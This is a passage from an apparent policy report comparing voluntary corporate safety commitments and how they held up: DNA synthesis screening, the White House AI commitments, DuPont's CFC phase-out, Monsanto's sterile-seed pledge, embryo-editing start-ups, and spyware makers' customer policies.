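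*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the 2024 test, only about 5% of providers stopped the orders.

Screening in the United States remained voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government published a national policy. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relaying a report in *Science*). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. For the first time, a supplier that doesn't screen stands to lose a large group of American customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to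 verified screening real progress.

The policy still leaves large gaps, since it doesn't cover privately funded buyers, buyers abroad or machines already in laboratories. The federal agency responsible for carrying it out, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may not get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close the domestic gap and that the text of a suitable law already exists.

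The history gives some support to the argument that voluntary commitments can serve as a bridge to binding rules. Companies began screening voluntarily, and part of the practice became a binding condition while they were still doing it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), written before the new policy, found that the industry supported mandatory screening. But the voluntary practice had to last 17 years. The companies' example was also not the only cause of the new rules, which owe a good deal to fears that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

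### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, label AI-generated sound and images, and protect their model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched the best existing one.

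Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point for an item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

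The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on model weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but 17% matches the company scores they describe.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The study counted only what companies had published, and only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. A company may have good security and sensible reasons for not describing it. Some scores were also too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling their output, and all 16 companies earned a point for having an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government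 consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The forum may have helped its members keep their commitments, but the largest developers had more staff, more to report and more public attention before they joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to correct for such earlier differences between members and non-members in the chemical industry, and nobody has done this for AI.

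Even so, self-interest seems to have mattered here too. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer gave evidence of strong security, which is expensive and hard for customers to see. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws doesn't fit this pattern. Such schemes are fairly cheap and work better when people know about them, yet the average score was only 34%.

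### Enforcement in the three programmes

The five questions show how little stood behind any of these promises.

| Question | Responsible Care before certification | DNA screening before November 2026 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did keeping the promise cost? | Little for safety, often a lot for pollution | Software, staff time and some lost orders | Little for reporting, much more for security |
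| Were rivals bound? | Only if they belonged to the trade body | Only if they chose to join | Only if they signed |
| Who could notice a breach? | Anyone who analysed the government's emissions data | Hardly anyone, without placing a test order | Outsiders, where companies published evidence |
| What did a breach cost? | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives | Little, unless it became public | Criticism |
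| Who could change the promise? | The trade body | The consortium and its members | The companies, in practice |

Of the three, the chemical companies were the easiest to observe, since the government published their emissions every year. Even so, members of the programme didn't improve faster than other companies. Separating the programme's effect from differences in size, products and membership took years of statistical work, and the managers responsible might have moved on by the time the results appeared. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their security or their internal use of models, so outsiders would have even less evidence for judging their promises.

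## Giving up a profitable product: CFCs, sterile seeds and embryo editing

The Responsible Care program called for chemical companies to pollute less while making the same products. In 1975, DuPont had made a harder promise to stop making CFCs, one of its best-known products, if scientific evidence showed they were harmful. It did eventually stop, so people often cite the case as proof that a conditional refusal can work.

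### DuPont's promise about CFCs

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the name Freon. These cheap, non-toxic gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew foam and cleaned electronic parts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s the company had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

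DuPont replied in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting the ozone layer. It didn't specify who would judge the evidence, how much ozone loss would count as a hazard or how quickly it would stop. A federal task force that year named a judge in advance, recommending restrictions on CFCs if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed its own assessment.

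DuPont publicly treated the theory as unproven. Two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling it "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study of the company. The industry put $3–5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

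DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before the science was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would remove them from its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They also had too many factories for the remaining demand, so CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. By the time DuPont had to decide whether to keep its promise, CFCs were earning much less than they might have.

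### Substitutes that nobody would buy

DuPont had begun looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 it reported that several compounds would work for some uses. At about that time the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate uses other than aerosols. DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist the proposal. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its estimate to 2–4%, and the new Reagan administration was reluctant to add more rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, its chairman by 1988, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

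That was a reasonable business decision, but it made the promise harder to keep. If the evidence had become overwhelming in 1984, keeping the promise would have left DuPont's customers without a refrigerant for years, and the company could have cited their need as a reason to wait. A company that seriously expects to stop making something will usually pay to develop a replacement.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Researchers disagreed about the cause. CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level and was still growing. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling how this growth would affect the ozone layer and found significant losses in almost every scenario. Steed and the head of the trade association also believed that the US would impose strict rules unless the industry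 acted.

DuPont changed its position that September. It still saw "no immediate hazard" in current emissions, but it thought it prudent to limit them worldwide and supported an international agreement. It also said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if there was an incentive. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont preferred the treaty to faster rules at home, and that its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

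### Twenty days in March 1988

On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an expert group called the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended winding down production, and senior managers agreed within a week. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter and nearly 13 years after the advertisement, DuPont announced a complete phase-out.

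The timetable then got shorter. In June 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. In October 1991, after new findings that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, DuPont brought its own deadline forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons, a related group of gases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*. Its executives also urged the EPA to speed up, and President George Bush set a national deadline of the end of 1995. But the promise to stop selling CFCs in DuPont's April 1992 advertisement covered only the United States and "other developed countries". The treaty let developing countries keep using them until 2010. A reader of the 1975 promise would not have expected a geographical limit, since CFCs harm the ozone layer wherever they are released.

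### Science, regulation or advantage

DuPont attributed the decision to science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account, because the company reversed itself within days of the panel's report. Science explains the 1986 change less well, because DuPont was still denying any immediate danger at the time. The company also responded to a forecast of 16% ozone loss by lobbying against regulation, yet responded to a measured loss of 3% or less by stopping production. These reactions are consistent only if DuPont counted measurements as reputable evidence and forecasts as speculation.

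Expected regulation explains DuPont's position in 1986 much better. DuPont had lost business to European producers after an American restriction, and it wanted the next one to cover all producers. By March 1988 the treaty already required it to give up half its production, and its managers knew that the panel's findings would probably mean giving up the rest sooner. An executive at ICI, a British rival, thought it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would disappear.

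DuPont could also hope to profit from substitutes. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, so revenue would hold steady even if volume fell by 80–90%. The substitutes were also hard to make, which would keep small competitors out. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, spoke of "a tremendous market potential" once regulation removed most of the $3 billion CFC market. But these profits were uncertain. The main candidate, 134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, and DuPont had recently lost a promising solvent when it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Electronics firms later switched to water-based cleaning rather than wait for DuPont's product. Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and put limits on one family of substitutes.

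Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives together. Most likely, regulation led DuPont to act by making the substitutes saleable, and the panel's report determined when it acted. DuPont had known about some of the substitutes in 1980 and shelved them, so they were evidently worth little to it while cheap CFCs remained legal. The 1975 promise probably had less influence. Heckert was still citing it 20 days before the phase-out, in a letter arguing that nothing drastic was necessary. At most, the promise would have made DuPont look dishonest if it had kept selling CFCs after the panel reported.

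### Why the judge of a condition matters

A company doesn't have to lie to judge its own condition too leniently. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a product is harmful. Stopping would cost the company *C*. If it carries on and the product is harmful, the company loses *L* through lawsuits and lost custom, while everyone together loses *H*. A company that looks only at its own money will stop when

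*p* > *C*/*L*,

whereas somebody who counted all the harm would stop when *p* > *C*/*H*, if the company's loss were the only cost of stopping. With *C* at 100, *L* at 150 and *H* at 2,000, the company waits until it is 67% sure and the public would want it to stop at 5%. Both may agree completely about the evidence.

If a substitute cuts the cost of stopping from 100 to 30, the company's threshold for stopping drops from 67% to 20%. This may be much of what happened at DuPont between 1980 and 1988, when the evidence got stronger and the company also needed less of it. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a case study for business students, asks why DuPont didn't use science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s. One answer is that stopping would have cost DuPont far more at the time than being wrong.

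Naming an outside judge in advance, as the federal task force did, removes this bias but not the uncertainty. The Academy's forecasts of ozone loss fell from 16% to 2–4% in a few years, and a company bound by them might have closed its factories in 1980 and wanted to reopen them in 1983. Waiting for measured harm would have avoided that, but CFCs last so long that nearly all of those ever released were still in the air in the early 1970s. By the time anyone could measure the damage, the CFCs already in the air were going to cause more. So a condition meant to prevent lasting harm has to rest on forecasts, which are the easiest kind of evidence for a company to dispute. AI companies that judge for themselves whether they have reached their danger thresholds have the same freedom to dispute the evidence.

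### Monsanto and the seeds it never sold

Monsanto's promise on sterile seeds was unconditional. In the 1990s the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, patented a genetic switch that makes a crop's seeds sterile, so farmers could sell the harvest but not replant it. Opponents called it Terminator. A department spokesman compared it to copyright protection and said it would help American companies open markets in poorer countries, where many farmers rely on saved seed.

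In 1998 Monsanto announced plans to merge with Delta and Pine Land, which made it the main target of the protests. In April 1999 it promised not to commercialize the technology until an independent review was complete. On 4 October its chief executive went further in a letter to Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, who had raised his concerns with Monsanto's board. *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (Shapiro, 1999) announced "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies".

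The commitment covered every crop and had no end date, but it ruled out only sales, so Monsanto remained free to do research. It also applied only to sterility. Monsanto held patents on other genetic switches, which would leave the seed fertile, and had studied one that would turn off just the engineered trait, such as resistance to a pest. Shapiro wrote of these that "we do not rule out their future development and use". He also acknowledged that the company was giving up little, since it didn't yet own any sterile seed technology, and the version it hoped to acquire was at least five years from market and might never work.

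#### Three extra words

In its report on its pledges for 2005, Monsanto described the commitment as a promise not to commercialise sterile seeds "in food crops". That wording would have left it free to use them in cotton, Delta and Pine Land's main business. Ban Terminator, a campaign supported by more than 370 organisations, publicised the phrase on 21 February 2006. In the correspondence that followed, which ETC Group (2006) published, Monsanto changed its account within a week.

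| Date in February 2006 | What Monsanto wrote |
|---|---|
| 22nd | It stood by its commitment on "food crops", had not changed its policy and constantly re-evaluated its position. |
| 24th | The commitment applied to "all of our agricultural crops". |
| 27th | It apologised for the confusion, promised to remove the words from its website and said it would not use methods that make seeds sterile. "Period." |

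Monsanto first replied that re-evaluating its position was nothing new, and quoted Shapiro's sentence about not ruling out future development. But Shapiro was writing there about the switches that leave seeds fertile. Anyone with the original letter could check this, so a company's critics have good reason to want its promises to be precise and public.

ETC Group, which campaigns against the technology, didn't believe the phrase was an accident, because a Monsanto representative had described the policy to an ETC Group staff member in the same terms a month earlier. ETC Group also pointed out that Monsanto could still change any part of the pledge whenever it liked. The apology didn't settle the wording. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, which is sympathetic to biotechnology, quotes a later text as Monsanto's "current pledge", and that text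 again covers only food crops.

#### A strong promise or a weak product?

Monsanto finally bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, gaining a share in the technology it had promised not to sell. This was the closest the pledge came to being tested, and Monsanto still didn't sell sterile seeds. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Because the pledge was a letter from Monsanto's chief executive to a foundation, nobody had an obvious way to hold Bayer to it, but by then it mattered little. The original patents have expired, and according to the Genetic Literacy Project, nobody has ever planted such seeds commercially.

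The weakness of the product mostly explains Monsanto's refusal to sell sterile seeds. The technology was unfinished when Monsanto gave it up. Many farmers already buy new seed every year because they plant hybrids, whose offspring grow unevenly. A genetic switch that turned off only the engineered trait, leaving the seeds fertile, would protect much of Monsanto's investment with less public anger. Governments also adopted an international moratorium on sterile seeds in 2006, so a company's own promise was not the only obstacle to selling them.

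Seed companies still had a reason to want sterile seeds, which would have protected their varieties in countries where they could not realistically sue every farmer who saved seed. Companies and public institutions have continued to patent related methods. The pledge probably helped keep the seeds off the market by giving campaigners a written commitment to hold Monsanto to. But Monsanto never had a finished, profitable product that it could sell, so we cannot tell how much commercial pressure the pledge would have withstood.

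The absolute wording also had a disadvantage. Many organic farmers want to stop engineered genes from spreading in from neighbouring fields, and sterile plants can't spread them. The environmental writer Mark Lynas and the biologist Lucia de Souza argue that a continued ban could hold back useful crops, including plants that produce vaccines. A company could revise a conditional promise in response to such arguments, but somebody would have to decide when they were good enough.

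### Embryo editing and the newcomers

DuPont and Monsanto were each large enough for their decisions to affect a whole market. The established companies all refused to edit human embryos, but new companies appeared that had never promised not to.

Gene-editing treatments for patients make changes that the patients' children won't inherit. Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit any mistake. Mistakes are also hard to find beforehand, because an editing tool may alter some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing.

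Scientists have asked for restraint in embryo editing since the technique became practical. An international summit in December 2015 concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible at that stage, according to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison for the work. In March 2019 leading scientists called for a moratorium but not a permanent ban, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*.

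In August 2019, 13 gene-editing companies, including CRISPR Therapeutics, Editas Medicine and Intellia Therapeutics, said they would not support editing embryos for human implantation "unless and until" the ethical and safety questions had been adequately addressed. Their trade body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (2019), published the joint statement. Like DuPont in its advertisement, the companies did not say who would decide whether their condition had been met.

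The refusal cost them little, because they were all developing treatments for patients. There was also hardly any medical market for embryo editing to give up. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, in which researchers estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year were to couples who couldn't do this. The larger market, if it ever exists, will be for enhancement. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that most people in the room wanted to make smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could do this, since intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing.

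#### The companies of 2025

In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR about her plans for Manhattan Project, a company later renamed Manhattan Genomics. Michigan Public (2025) described it as the first company to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Tie wanted to do this openly, "in the light". Two other companies had similar ambitions. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and that its investors included Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

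By the spring of 2026 the field had shrunk, though for reasons that had little to do with scientists' objections.

| Company | Launched | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | 2025 | Had stopped operating in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | 2025 | Closed in March, which Tie put down to conflict between its founders |
| Preventive | October 2025 | Active in May |
| Origin Genomics | March 2026, by Tie | Active in May |

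A WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of embryo editing, attributed the two closures to money and internal conflict. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reported that the other two companies were still pursuing their plans in May. Scientific disapproval may have made it harder for the two that closed to find money and staff, but neither gave that as its reason for closing.

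Some of the newcomers have close ties to the established field. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, did his doctorate with Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate for gene editing, and founded another company with her, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Doudna also co-founded Caribou Biosciences, which signed the 2019 statement. The signatories could make promises only for their own companies, not for others with the same training who found new investors.

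None of the 13 companies had to lose business or change its mind for this refusal to come under pressure, so competition alone doesn't explain it. If 50 people could each raise the money for a company to do what the 13 refused to do, and each had a 2% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. More refusals from established companies would lower that chance only if they discouraged some of the 50. The people who try will also tend to be those who take the objections least seriously.

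They are also likely to be optimistic about the science. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies estimated that the necessary research would take "much more than a decade". If each company decides for itself whether the questions have been answered, the most optimistic company will act first.

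#### What does bind a newcomer

American law has so far been more effective than the 2019 statement. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and allowed time for debate. But Congress has to renew it every year, and Manhattan Genomics was campaigning to revise it before the company closed. Tie has since pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026).

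The rider also applies only in the United States. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Undark cites. Origin Genomics has promised to work only in the United States, a new corporate refusal that has not yet been tested.

Patent owners can bind newcomers too. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two of the more precise editing methods, and its licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A start-up that needs those methods must accept the condition whatever its founders believe, and the institute could presumably sue if the start-up broke it. This refusal to supply depends on the institute controlling something that others need, so it will weaken as the patents expire or other methods catch up. Non-profit and government laboratories also don't need a written licence for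 their own research.

The last column of the table below covers the 13 companies that signed the 2019 statement, since the newcomers had made no such promise.

| Question | DuPont and CFCs | Monsanto and sterile seeds | Gene-editing companies and embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | A large product with poor margins, partly offset by the hope of selling dearer substitutes | Almost nothing in 1999, and an unproven product after 2007 | Almost nothing, since they sold or planned other treatments |
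| Were rivals bound? | Not until the Montreal Protocol | Not by the pledge, though other seed companies made similar ones and governments adopted a moratorium in 2006 | Not by the statement, though American law restricted everyone in the country |
| Who could notice a breach? | Anyone could see that DuPont still made CFCs, but DuPont decided whether its condition applied | Farmers and campaigners, if the seeds went on sale or the wording changed | Regulators at home, but perhaps nobody for some time if the work moved abroad |
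| What did a breach cost? | Criticism, and probably some goodwill in Washington | A campaign by hundreds of organisations and distrust among farmers | Probably trouble with the regulators and scientists they relied on |
| Who could change the promise? | Management | Management, and Bayer's after 2018 | Each company's management |

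## Spyware makers' promises about their customers

Commercial spyware lets a government agency secretly read the messages on somebody's phone, and often switch on its microphone and camera. Private companies make it and sell it to police forces and intelligence services, which say they need it to catch terrorists and organised criminals. A spyware maker may have little else to sell, so it can hardly give up its product as DuPont gave up CFCs. Instead, it usually promises to sell only to acceptable governments for acceptable purposes, and to cut off customers who break the rules. Keeping that promise depends partly on what a foreign state does after the sale.

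The spyware market is large and hard to follow. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. Many sales go through brokers and resellers, which the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes as a gap in current policy. Three of the best-known makers have published promises about their customers, and outsiders have been able to check some of what happened afterward.

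### Hacking Team

According to The Intercept (2015), Hacking Team, a company in Milan, said in a customer policy on its website that it sold only to governments, investigated allegations of abuse and complied with international blacklists. But it never confirmed who its clients were, or gave an example of one it had cut off over human rights.

In July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails and files. According to Citizen Lab (2015), a research group at the University of Toronto, these confirmed its earlier findings that the company had sold to Ethiopia, Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. Gizmodo reported that Hacking Team sold to Sudan's intelligence service in 2012 and stopped in 2014, after pressure from a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions.

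Human Rights Watch wrote to Hacking Team in February 2014 about attempts to spy on employees of ESAT, an EthiopianSatellite television service. Hacking Team (2015) later said that it had investigated, suspended its Ethiopian client that autumn and eventually ended the relationship. But Human Rights Watch (2015) reviewed the leaked emails and found that the company had continued to train Ethiopian agents and negotiate further contracts despite repeated reports of abuse. Both accounts can be true if the suspension was brief, which would make it a mild punishment.

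Hacking Team argued in its defence that misuse is very hard to prove, and that the laws of a client's own country govern how it uses the software. The Ethiopian client had told the company that the surveillance was justified. If a seller accepts that answer, the government accused of abuse decides whether any abuse took place.

Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016. A new owner took over the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the software was his company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version. Ten years after the leak, outsiders were still the first to reveal how customers used the product.

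### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group makes the spyware Pegasus. In June 2019, after reports that customers had used Pegasus against dissidents, NSO's majority owner, the British private equity firm Novalpina Capital, promised a "significant enhancement of respect for human rights" (Kirchgaessner and Swaine, 2019, *WhatsApp spyware*). On 10 September, NSO published a human rights policy based on United Nations principles and said that clients would have to follow it (Ravet, 2019, *NSO Commits to U.N. Human Rights Principles*). NSO Group (2019) claimed to be the only company in its sector with such standards. Amnesty International's *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) called the policy a step forward "on the surface" and asked governments for tougher legal requirements.

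WhatsApp sued NSO the following month over an attempt to infect about 1,400 devices. It said the targets included more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). The attack took place in May 2019, before the policy existed, so it can't show that NSO broke it. There is better evidence from El Salvador, where somebody used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of the news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021, and more often in the days before major investigations appeared, according to Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026).

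In July 2021 a group of news organisations, working with Amnesty, reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected as of interest. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets. The list alone doesn't prove surveillance, but the traces found on the phones are stronger evidence of it.

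#### What penalties did

The US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO in November 2021, which restricted American companies from supplying it. That month, Israel cut the number of countries to which its firms could readily sell such tools from 102 to 37. In August 2022, NSO laid off about 100 employees and said it would focus on customers in NATO countries. Its choice of customers therefore seems to have changed more in the year after governments intervened than in the two years after it published its policy.

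The courts have had a weaker effect. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO, but the judge found this excessive and cut it to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had said in 2021 that ending contracts with five clients over misuse had cost it more than $100 million, or about $20 million each. The reduced damages were about a fifth of that average.

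The judge also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users, which NSO had warned could put it out of business. The order matters only if somebody can prove a breach. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of ignoring it, citing 23 new accounts that looked like NSO's testing. WhatsApp didn't fully explain how it had found them, because spyware makers could use the details to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that the judge ruled on 16 October that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence". The ruling leaves open whether NSO obeyed the order.

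El Faro's journalists asked a court to make NSO name the client who had spied on them. A judge in California dismissed their case on 30 September 2026 because she was not persuaded that it belonged there. Their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute said they would appeal.

In 2021, Novalpina, which had promised the reforms, lost control of the fund that owned NSO when its partners fell out. American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control of NSO in October 2025. The people responsible for NSO's 2019 promise have therefore changed more than once.

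### Paragon

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, tried to distinguish itself from NSO. In 2021 one of its executives said that "authoritarian or non-democratic regimes would never be customers", according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Its chairman, John Fleming, later said that its customers were "a select group of global democracies", principally the United States and its allies, and that it prohibited them from targeting journalists, according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. But he wouldn't define "global democracies" or explain how Paragon enforced its rules, according to TechNadu's *Paragon Spyware Maker Confirms Selling to the US Government and Allied Nations*. The definition could matter because Citizen Lab's list of suspected customers includes Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, as well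 as Australia, Canada and Denmark.

Even so, Paragon's trouble came from Italy, a country that any definition would include. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that somebody had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a charity that rescues migrants at sea. LaPresse (2025) reported on 6 February that Paragon had suspended its Italian contract when the first allegations appeared, and ended it once these two had come forward.

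Paragon said it offered Italy a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and ended the contracts because the authorities declined. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, a parliamentary committee gave a slightly different account, in which the decision to end the contracts followed the suspension "in any case". Whoever made the final decision, Paragon needed its customer's cooperation to learn what the customer had done. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Italian prosecutors had confirmed that journalists and activists were among the targets.

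Paragon deserves some credit for cutting off a customer within about a week. An American private equity firm had bought it two months earlier, reportedly for $500 million plus $400 million more if it met performance targets, so losing a customer may have cost the sellers money. But Paragon acted after WhatsApp exposed the surveillance, and nobody has shown that it would have noticed otherwise.

#### The American contract

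US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. In October, a week after the press reported the contract, the Biden administration stopped work on it to check whether it complied with an order restricting federal use of risky spyware. The Trump administration reactivated the contract in August 2025, and ICE closed it on 20 January 2026.

It is still unclear which spyware ICE uses. On 1 April 2026 its acting director told members of Congress that he had approved a spyware tool for investigating drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but didn't name it. The Department of Homeland Security said in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, but wouldn't say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools. Michigan Public points out that the service could have moved to a contract with another company. In a July letter published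 by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters wrote that ICE and the department had given his committee's staff no substantive answer to requests going back to December.

The news site 404 Media sued for the records and received 77 of 673 pages, most of them heavily redacted. In one document, Paragon told ICE that it had "hard coded" its ethical principles into its software. It also said that a special team helped customers by "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution", according to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*. Police have legitimate reasons to keep an investigation secret, but this help also makes it harder for victims and researchers to discover misuse. Paragon learned of the Italian cases because victims and researchers had discovered the misuse.

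Paragon is now part of REDLattice, an American company that announced plans in September 2026 to list on the Nasdaq. The two earned $267 million in the year to June, 29% more than the year before, according to Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*. A listing would require the company to disclose more and would bring in shareholders who expect growth. The deal still needed approval in late October, and the other party's shareholders had extended its deadline to June 2027, according to Equibles' *BEAG · Bold Eagle Acquisition Corp. · Documents*.

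### When companies cut off a customer

All three companies say they have ended contracts, and the known cases have similar causes.

| Seller and customer | What the seller did | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team and Sudan | Stopped sales in 2014 | Pressure from a UN sanctions panel |
| Hacking Team and Ethiopia | By its own account, suspended service in autumn 2014 and later ended the relationship | Research by Citizen Lab and a letter from Human Rights Watch |
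| NSO and Dubai | Ended the contract after an alert in August 2020 | NSO learned that its spyware had reached the phones of the ruler's former wife and her British lawyers |
| Paragon and Italy | Suspended the contract, then ended it in February 2025 | WhatsApp's warnings, after which two targets came forward |

NSO's action over Dubai is the best example of a seller policing itself. An adviser to the company phoned one of the lawyers to warn her about the hacking. But a Citizen Lab researcher discovered it at about the same time, and the victims were unusually well connected, so a journalist in a small country would be less likely to get such a warning.

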